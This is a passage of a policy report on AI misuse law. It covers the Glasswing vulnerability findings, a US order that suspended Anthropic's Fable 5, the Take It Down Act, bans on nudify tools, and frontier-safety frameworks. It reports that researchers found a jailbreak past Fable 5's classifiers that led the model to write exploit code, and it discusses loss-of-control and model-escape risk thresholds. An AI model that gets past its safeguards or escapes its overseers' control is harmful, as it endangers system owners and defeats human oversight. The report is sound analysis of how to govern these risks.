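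The quality of the findings is also disputed. The outside firms judged 94.2% of the flaws they reviewed to be real, but a real flaw may be trivial. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also could not reconcile the dashboard's 421 patched findings with the 202 marked as fixed in the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic withholds the details and asks for trust.

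Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders confirm later that it hasn't altered the record but doesn't help them judge the findings now. Anthropic could safely publish more totals, such as how many reports each maintainer rejected and how old the unfixed ones are.

OpenAI's results have the same imbalance between the costs of searching and repair. GPT-6 Cyber's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million according to The Vanguard USA, or about $1,300 for each of its 948 working exploits. The Vanguard USA, citing the trade publication CyberScoop, also reports that owners have patched all the flaws, but The Indian Express (2026) reports only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes for Firefox and that OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers proposed patches for the critical flaws.

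Both companies are paying for help. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI founded Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to work with maintainers. Credits buy more use of a model, which helps with drafting patches, but there are too few people to check them. A rule for anyone who searches other people's code on this scale could require a tested patch with each report and a pace of reporting agreed with the maintainer. This would burden the searchers little compared with how much the reports burden volunteers.

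### The order of 12 June 2026

Vetted access is voluntary, but in June 2026 the US government tried compulsion. On 2 June President Trump had signed the executive order on classified cyber benchmarks and voluntary government access to models. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

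On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everybody within hours.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

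*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, who said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair it, and that a rule of recalling models over such narrow findings would halt new releases across the industry.

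Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that it believed were probably harmless, to leave a wide margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak could therefore get past the classifiers and obtain only what defenders ask for every day, and Anthropic says this is what happened. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit.

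The company ran these tests on its own product, but they measure the right thing, marginal risk. If the results are correct, the order took almost nothing away from attackers. The government could still worry that a method found within three days of the release might lead to worse ones. That worry would justify urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason to cut off every customer before the testing was done.

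Commerce then lifted the order in stages. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, so the more dangerous version came back first. That same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

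Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what had changed:

- Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time.
- It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing.
- It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

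The government's testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The fix burdened defenders, because the new classifier wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging. The government got better access and a fix for one technique, and neither depended on anyone's nationality.

### Whether an answer from a chatbot is an export

Commerce cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets officials demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which binds a single company immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

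A chip is an item that somebody ships, but with a model, Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary to build a cyberweapon. Control over all use of the model is the hardest to defend, because Commerce has not traditionally treated remote use of software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

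Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce took this position in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that the cloud industry still relies on them. The law firm accepts that the fear of foreign intelligence services had a factual basis. But it says a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, has never before been imposed on these grounds.

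The law treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's user receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, so nothing has been released. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, which is called distillation. But the regulations exempt compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously work back from them to the source code, and distillation looks similar.

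### An earlier attempt to control hacking tools

Export officials had faced the dual-use problem in security work before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about forty states coordinate their export controls, added tools for "intrusion software" to its lists to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The new controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

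That wording covered a lot of defensive work. When Commerce proposed American rules in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker or discuss an exploit with a colleague abroad. Commerce did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to negotiate. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect in 2022, with an exception that lets companies send many security tools to most countries without a licence. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

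It took more than eight years to arrive at a rule based on purpose and permission, the same basis computer-crime law had started with. The June order had no exemption for flaw disclosure, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 so that partners could find and report flaws. Commerce added an exemption for partners two weeks later, but it could have applied the lesson of 2017 in its first letter.

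Copying the 2022 exception for a public chatbot would be harder. A company that sells a hacking tool has a named buyer and can ask what the tool is for, whereas hundreds of millions of people have access to Anthropic's model, according to its statement. In a vetted-access programme, the company again knows who its customers are. Export licensing could therefore work reasonably well for the most permissive tiers, where there are few customers and the US government already helps to review them, and for the transfer of weights abroad. It suits a general service badly because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone has permission to test a system. A control based on nationality shuts out the foreign maintainers of software that Americans use and does not restrict American criminals.

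The government had a real need that week, since it believed a product on the market was dangerous, the company disagreed, and the recent executive order gave the government no power to insist. An online service is also easier to recall than a physical good because the company can switch it off. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the country lacks both a standard way to evaluate such concerns and remedies in proportion to them. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards. Dario Amodei had himself called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions, days before the letter.

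The draft severity scale for jailbreaks could supply part of the standard. It rates how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A statute could let officials set a deadline for a fix when the score is low, restrict the affected functions to verified users when it is higher, and suspend the model only for the highest scores. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same. Anthropic and Amazon are helping to write the scale, so CAISI or another body with no stake in the product should do the scoring.

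## Rules for synthetic media

As in security testing, permission often makes a fake picture or voice acceptable, in this case permission from the person it imitates. But a child cannot give permission, the victim of a voice-cloning fraud is usually not the person whose voice was cloned, and politicians have no general right to approve how others portray them. Rules on synthetic media therefore have to distinguish at least four harms.

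| Harm | What makes it wrong | Who can usually limit it soonest | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of adults | The person shown did not agree | The seller of the tool, then the website | New laws on intimate images |
| Child sexual abuse material | It shows a child, whatever anyone agreed to | The seller of the tool, the website and the police | Criminal laws older than generative AI |
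| Fraud by impersonation | A lie persuades someone to pay | The bank, the telephone company or the site that ran the advertisement | Fraud law |
| Political deception | Voters believe something false | Opponents, journalists and websites | Defamation law and disputed election laws |

### The crime of publishing a fake

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent. It calls an AI-made image a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, so an obvious cartoon falls outside. When the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the accused knowingly published it and that:

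- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern
- the accused meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational

The test for a real photograph is almost the same, but prosecutors must show that the accused knew, or should have known, that the person pictured expected privacy. If that person is under 18, prosecutors do not have to prove harm or lack of consent, but they must prove that the accused intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone. These offences do not cover pictures that already count as child pornography or obscene depictions of child abuse, which prosecutors can pursue under older statutes with longer sentences.

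The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish is also a crime, so the law covers a blackmailer who sends a fake only to the person it shows. Threatening to publish a real photograph carries the same maximum as publishing it, but for a forgery the maximum falls to 18 months for images of adults and 30 months for images of minors. It is hard to see why, since the victim may fear the fake just as much. Making a fake without publishing it or threatening to do so is not one of these offences.

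The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make over 700 images for a site dedicated to child abuse material, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He was later sentenced to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. That is far above the Act's own maximums, and he had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse, so his case is poor evidence of what the new offence adds by itself. It does show that a refusal by one company would have done little to stop a determined offender.

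The Act gives victims no express right to sue, according to the NAAG, an association of state attorneys general, and courts have not settled whether an earlier federal right to sue over intimate images covers forgeries. NCOSE, a campaign group against sexual exploitation, supports the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue people who distribute AI-made images or threaten to (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026).

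### Removal within 48 hours

The Act's second part applies to websites and apps that mainly let users share material, and to services that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). The person shown, or a representative, sends a signed request that identifies the picture, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The 48-hour deadline starts when the platform receives a valid request. A platform that does not reasonably comply risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

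Under the Take It Down Act, a victim need not prove harm to have a picture removed, and the removal rules contain no exception for matters of public concern. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises the Act partly because the removal rules may cover more material than the crime does. The rules differ because nobody could complete a criminal inquiry within the two days allowed for removal, but the difference leaves a news site's moderators without a clear legal reason to refuse a request.

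Before enforcement began in May 2026, the FTC sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. A day after it began, the FTC (2026) warned 12 websites that offer to undress people in photographs. It told the sites that they appeared to have no process for removing the pictures, but did not object to the undressing itself, which the Act doesn't ban. An undressing site could perhaps comply by adding a form for removal requests, and one that shows each picture only to the customer might argue that the Act does not cover it. The FTC said its letters were not formal determinations.

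In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose removal requests had gone 48 hours without a result. It does not appear to have sued any platform under the Act by early December. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security have gone further, seizing the domain names of two sites that distributed sexual deepfakes, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com.

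There are no good figures on how often platforms now meet the deadline. The most useful evidence is an experiment from before the Act, in which Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-made nude images on X in 2024. They reported half as copyright violations and half as violations of X's policy on nonconsensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks. The experiment was small and covered only one site, but it suggests that platforms act faster when a statute backs the request. The 48-hour deadline gives victims similar legal backing, and repeating the experiment would show whether it works as well.

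The rule on copies is also weak. Besides removing the reported picture, a platform must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", which platforms look for by matching digital fingerprints, or hashes. Thakker, a law student at Berkeley, warns that even a slight alteration changes the hash, so victims may need a separate request for every altered version. That is true of the simplest hashes, but others still match after resizing or a small crop. None can match a newly generated fake. Messaging services that encrypt their users' messages cannot check them for copies on their own computers.

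The FTC's chairman has asked large platforms to consider hashing the pictures they remove and sharing the hashes with StopNCII.org and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Legislators could require platforms to do this and to match near copies too. Looser matching catches more altered fakes but also removes more lawful pictures, so the rule would need a limit on errors and a way to appeal.

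### The fear that platforms will remove too much

A platform that leaves up a picture it should have removed may have to pay $53,088, but the Act protects it from claims if it removes a lawful picture in good faith. If a moderator thinks there is only a 1% chance that a request is valid and the FTC would penalise a refusal, the expected cost of refusing is still about $531, far more than most sites earn from a single post. A platform that cares only about money would therefore remove almost anything on request.

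Thakker worries most about sex workers, who depend on lawful sexual images to find and screen customers. After Congress made platforms liable for promoting prostitution in 2018, several sites banned sex workers, who reported losing income and safety. The Act's removal process could cause similar harm because platforms do not have to verify who sent a request, so a rival, a stalker or a disapproving stranger could pose as the performer. The Act also lacks the counter-notice that American copyright law gives to users who think a removal was wrong.

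Victims' advocates worry more about abusive images staying up than about lawful ones being removed. NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* records that it and survivors of such abuse supported the bill, and NCOSE wants many more companies held to account for their part in the abuse. Neither group directly addresses over-removal, but one could reply that a site can restore a lawful picture a week later, whereas removing a fake nude does not undo a classmate having seen it, and others may have saved copies. The FTC can also penalise a platform only for failing to comply *reasonably*, which should protect one that rejects an obviously false request and records why.

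This reply defends the short deadline well but the missing safeguards less well, because platforms could remove a picture first and check the sender afterwards. Penalties for knowingly false requests and a right to have lawful pictures restored would place little burden on real victims. The FTC could also require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse, which would replace guesses about over-removal with numbers.

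### Bans on the tools

Pictures can be removed only after they are published, so some legislators also want to stop them from being made. They acted after xAI's chatbot Grok began posting undressed images of people, including children. The Record puts the number of images in the millions.

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, the amended law prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not put such a system on the market unless it has "adequate technical safeguards" against making this material. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's word for those who use a system, when they use it to make this material. Breaching the Act's prohibitions can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's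 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Much depends on which safeguards regulators accept as adequate. Since providers cannot check consent, most will probably block sexual images of all real people. Open-weight image models are harder to regulate because users can delete a filter in a minute, so regulators may not accept one as adequate. If so, a provider who cannot build a lasting filter would have to keep the weights off the European market or remove sexual images from the training data. The AI Act does not treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law would therefore apply to a schoolboy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo, while the AI Act would apply to the company that sold him the tool.

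Minnesota's ban is stricter. It prohibits websites and software developers from letting users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image of an intimate body part that the photograph did not show. *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes it as a strict-liability law, so a company can be liable without intending or knowing about the misuse. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can claim damages.

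The image service in the earlier invented example missed 2,500 undressing requests in a year. If each miss brought Minnesota's maximum fine, the service would owe $1.25 billion. Under the EU's wording, it might owe nothing if regulators considered its 95% detection rate adequate. Strict liability gives companies a reason to keep improving their filters, but a company that cannot block every such request may withdraw its image editor from the state instead.

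Oregon and Virginia have instead used existing law. *SpaceX Sued By States Over Grok's AI-Made Sexualized Pics* (Atkins, 2026) reports that their attorneys general sued SpaceX, which now runs Grok, under consumer protection laws on 23 November. They accuse it of rushing out the chatbot without the industry's standard safeguards. If they win, courts would judge a tool by what its competitors do, which is close to the EU's test.

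### Minnesota's law in court

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Minnesota law days before it took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and is far too broad. According to the Free Speech Center, xAI's complaints include the definition of "intimate part", which covers body parts that people routinely show in public. *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that an ordinary swimsuit photograph would probably not count as intimate under federal law. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had filed in support of the company.

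On 4 September the district judge refused to suspend the law. He held that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state. He did not assess whether the law was constitutional, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such cases. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the region put the law on hold while the appeal continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. As of early December, the law still appears to be on hold.

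Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, despises undressing apps but thinks the ban is clearly unconstitutional. He bases his argument on a 2020 ruling in which Minnesota's supreme court upheld an older state law against spreading private sexual images. The court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech and applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law that restricts speech to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The older law met this standard because it defined the images precisely, punished only people who spread them intentionally and without consent, and exempted journalism, medicine, art and education.

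The ban on tools is harder to defend under this test. A company can break it without any intent, and it seems to cover an adult who uses an app to make a nude picture of herself. Minnesota can reply that it regulates a product that does serious harm, and that punishing users one by one has failed. The state's attorney general says that using AI to undress people "robs the target of their dignity". The legislature passed the law with one vote against, but popularity does not decide a free-speech case. A version limited to images made without consent, with a defence for companies whose safeguards meet a stated standard, would have a better chance in court and would probably still cover the worst apps, which have no safeguards.

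Kosseff expects the appeal to help settle what a company must have known or intended before a state can hold it liable for its AI's output. The answer may also matter outside synthetic media. Weapons rules have rarely run into free-speech limits because most of them govern materials, laboratories, orders and access, and few people want to publish a nerve agent recipe as a form of expression. The famous exception is the 1979 injunction against an article about the hydrogen bomb. Companies also set most of the limits on what chatbots may answer about biology, and the First Amendment restrains only governments. If a legislature made those limits compulsory and courts treated a model's answers as speech, the limits could face the test Minnesota's ban faces now.

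### Fraud and elections

Free speech is much less of an obstacle to rules on fraud, because the US Constitution does not protect lies told to take someone's money. The FTC's Impersonation Rule of 2024 forbids posing as a government body or a business with any technology. Blessing reports in *The FTC says its 2024 Impersonation Rule* that the agency has completed 14 actions under the rule and secured more than $80 million for consumers, though that figure does not show how much has reached them. The rule does not cover impersonation of private individuals, so a thief who clones a grandson's voice would face ordinary fraud charges instead.

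In September 2026 the agency asked for comments on whether to change the rule, or act in some other way, against advertising systems that may help such scams spread, according to Newsroom America. A duty on advertising platforms would work whether the voice in the advertisement was cloned, acted or real.

Elections are the opposite case, because American courts strongly protect even false political speech. Minnesota has a separate law against election deepfakes, which the social media company X challenged in 2025. An interviewee in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) argued that a candidate can already sue over a defamatory fake, and that the state could punish fakes used for a specific fraud but may not criminalise a whole category of content. The law professor Rozenshtein told Fortune he was almost certain courts would strike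 the law down, because the threat of prosecution would push platforms to delete anything that might be a deepfake.

That has not happened so far. A judge ruled in December 2025 that X could not yet bring one of its claims, and FindLaw describes the free-speech claim as still pending but on hold. Courts did block a comparable law in California. Legislators who want a lasting rule should probably limit it to provable lies that cause a definite harm, such as a deepfake of an official giving the wrong voting date, and exempt satire and insult.

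### Marking and labels

A government can require people to disclose that media is AI-generated where a ban on deceptive media would go too far. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Deployers who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, they need only disclose this in a way that does not spoil the work. The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

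China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover more of the steps between making content and viewing it. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it, and add a visible or audible label where the content could mislead the public. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The measures also forbid people to remove or forge labels. Platform checks make labels more likely to reach viewers, but the hidden label identifies the service that made the content, which may help the authorities trace critics in a country that punishes dissent.

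Labels are easily lost. Many sites strip metadata from uploads, and screenshots do not preserve it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a standard record of its origin to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A watermark embedded in the picture lasts longer, but Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed that passing an image through another generator can remove an invisible watermark with little visible change. Forgers who run an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out, and the victim of a faked telephone call has no file to check.

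Experiments on whether labels and warnings change belief give mixed results. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels on 7,579 Americans. All of them lowered belief in the posts' claims, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on people's stated willingness to engage with a post. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed participants deepfake videos of people confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the video when judging guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake. These were survey experiments, and people scrolling through a feed probably pay less attention to labels than volunteers do. Labels may also lead viewers to assume that unmarked fakes are genuine.

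Labels don't prevent the harm done by fake sexual images, because the woman shown is humiliated even if everybody knows the image is fake. A label could even weaken her legal position. An image must be indistinguishable from a real one to count as a digital forgery, so a publisher who stamps "made with AI" on it might argue that no reasonable viewer would be deceived. A law that requires labels should state that a label is no defence to publishing intimate images. Labels help most with political media and news pictures, where honest makers cooperate and viewers want to know what is real.

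### Why few duties depend on tests before release

Testing a model's capability before release is central to the rules on weapons and cyberattacks, but it is less useful for synthetic media. Strahler had more than a hundred models to choose from, so testing whether one more could make a convincing fake would prevent very little. That ability is also useful to film studios and advertisers. For manipulation, OpenAI too relies mainly on monitoring after release.

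Testing the finished product is more useful. To judge whether a seller's safeguards are adequate, a regulator could have testers upload photographs of adult volunteers and count how many undressing requests succeed. It could also require sellers of voice cloning to show that they check for the speaker's recorded consent. Such tests measure whether the seller has blocked a known abuse, and they can be repeated whenever the product changes.

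Testing whether a model can produce child abuse images faces a legal obstacle much like the one in the nuclear domain, because testers who get a model to produce such an image may commit a crime themselves. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers check models for this ability. Other legislators who want safeguards against such images would need a similar exemption, limited to named organisations and with strict rules for destroying whatever the tests produce.

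## Writing the rules that every domain shares

One company may have to follow the rules of all four domains. Some of its duties would be much the same in each, so legislators could write those duties once.

### The case for common rules

The best reason for common rules is that the same model can be misused in every domain. Someone who steals an advanced model's weights gets, in a single file, whatever help it can give with viruses, software flaws and fake pictures. Four separate laws requiring the developer to prevent theft would be redundant, because they would all protect the same file.

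Separate laws can also leave gaps. Each covers the harm its drafters had in mind, so a chatbot that helped someone make a nerve agent might fall outside both a law on DNA orders and a law on software flaws. Attackers can combine domains. A criminal might forge an identity document with an image generator and use it to apply for vetted access to a cybersecurity model. An agency that oversees only synthetic media might never hear of the application, and one that oversees only cybersecurity would see what looked like a verified customer.

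Duplicate duties also take money and staff away from safety work. OpenAI answered to California and the EU in one document, which suggests that the two require many of the same things. Technology groups complain that differing state rules create an excessive compliance burden, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Companies that just want weaker rules make the same complaint, but it is fair wherever a second report gives regulators no new information.

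In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, published by Homeland Security News Wire in October 2026, a legal scholar proposed another way to connect the rules. American law has mostly dealt with AI harms through rules for particular technologies, such as the Take It Down Act. The scholar considers these rules crucial but thinks they do not yet fit together. Under the proposal, legislators would start from the interests the law protects, including privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and then write duties for all the systems, organisations and people that can threaten those interests.

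This harm-centred approach groups a stolen medical database with a fake nude because both violate somebody's privacy, although one is cyber misuse and the other is synthetic media. Both victims could have the same right to complain and get help. The approach is less useful for telling a developer what to do before any harm occurs, because "safety" covers a virus, a bomb and a blackout, and each needs its own test. The approach also extends well beyond misuse. One of the scholar's examples is a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after heavy use of a role-playing chatbot, with no malicious user involved.

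### What the existing frameworks require

The broadest common framework covers all four domains but binds nobody. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is a draft guide for developers of general models that could seriously threaten public safety. It sets seven objectives:

1. Identify possible misuse by writing threat models before training.
2. Plan how to manage it.
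3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would be dangerous.
4. Measure the risk by testing the model's capabilities and red-teaming its safeguards.
5. Reduce the risk before release, and change or delay the release if too much remains.
6. Monitor how people use the model and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose these practices.

NIST's draft guide applies the same steps to nuclear weapons and to sexual images of real people. It asks developers to assess marginal risk and lists the documents that would show whether they had followed each practice. It also suggests what cloud companies, app stores and websites that host models can do. NIST wrote the draft partly to carry out President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still describes the guide as a voluntary draft.

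The EU's code of practice is voluntary too, but there is binding law behind it. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code gives them one way to show that they comply, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) explains. The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

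- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model

Developers have to repeat the cycle of assessing and reducing risks until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also look for systemic risks that are not on the list. Samwald and colleagues mention child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples to consider. However, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler models can make a convincing fake nude, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the code does not cover fake nudes, although the EU's separate ban on undressing tools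 does.

California's law is binding and has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

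These duties rest largely on one definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
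- carried out a cyberattack, or committed what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

Information that anyone can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form does not count.

### One threshold applied to four scenarios

The table applies California's definition to one scenario from each domain. **All the scenarios and figures are invented.**

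| Scenario | Harm | A single incident? | Did the model do something on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological: a model gives expert help to someone who releases a contagious virus | 20,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Nuclear: a model gives expert help to a group that already has stolen uranium and detonates a crude bomb | 30,000 deaths | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Cyber: an AI agent attacks a power grid without supervision | $3 billion in ruined equipment and goods | Yes | Yes | Covered |
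| Synthetic media: a million people are shown in fake nudes, each made by a different user | A million victims | No | No | Not covered |

A million victims is realistic, given UNICEF's estimate for children in just nine countries. The threshold doesn't cover them, because each picture counts as a separate incident with one victim, and because making a sexual image is not on the list of things the model must have done. A legislature that let regulators add up related incidents would remove only the first obstacle.

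Small changes to the cyber scenario also change the result. If criminals directed the agent at every step, as they did in several of the break-ins Anthropic recorded, the attack would have human oversight and fall outside the definition, although the damage would be the same. A thousand separate break-ins costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold.

Whether a fraud meets the threshold can depend on what counts as one "incident". Suppose that scam calls using cloned voices take $2,000 from each of a million people, or $2 billion in total. A prosecutor could argue that this was a single incident of theft if one unsupervised AI agent made all the calls. But if a thousand gangs shared the work, none of them would come near the threshold, even though the total loss would be the same.

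The definition covers risks as well as harm, so a developer must plan for the virus before anyone releases it. But most of the reporting duty begins only after something has gone wrong. If the police arrested the nuclear group before it built anything, the developer would generally have no critical incident to report, even if its model had given the group expert help for months.

For deepfakes, a second trigger would work better than a lower threshold, such as more than 1,000 people depicted without consent through one service in a month. Lowering the threshold to ten deaths would still miss all of the million victims, and it would add many smaller accidents and crimes to the regulator's work. The owner of the image service would have to file the report, and a regulator could compare it with victims' complaints.

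### Three American proposals

Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety by early December 2026. Two bills and Anthropic's draft bill would each give the federal government a way to stop a dangerous model. The table draws on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) for the FRONTIER Act, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) for the AI Kill Switch Act, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) for Anthropic's draft.

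| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with more duties for the biggest | Operators of systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year | Developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
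| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | The Department of Homeland Security | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Grounds | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a CBRN or cyber weapon, unsupervised AI crime or loss of control | An incident outside structured testing | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
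| State law | Bars new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | The sponsor wants federal rules to be a minimum | Overrides some state rules on the same three subjects |
| Status | In committee, under revision | In committee | Private draft |

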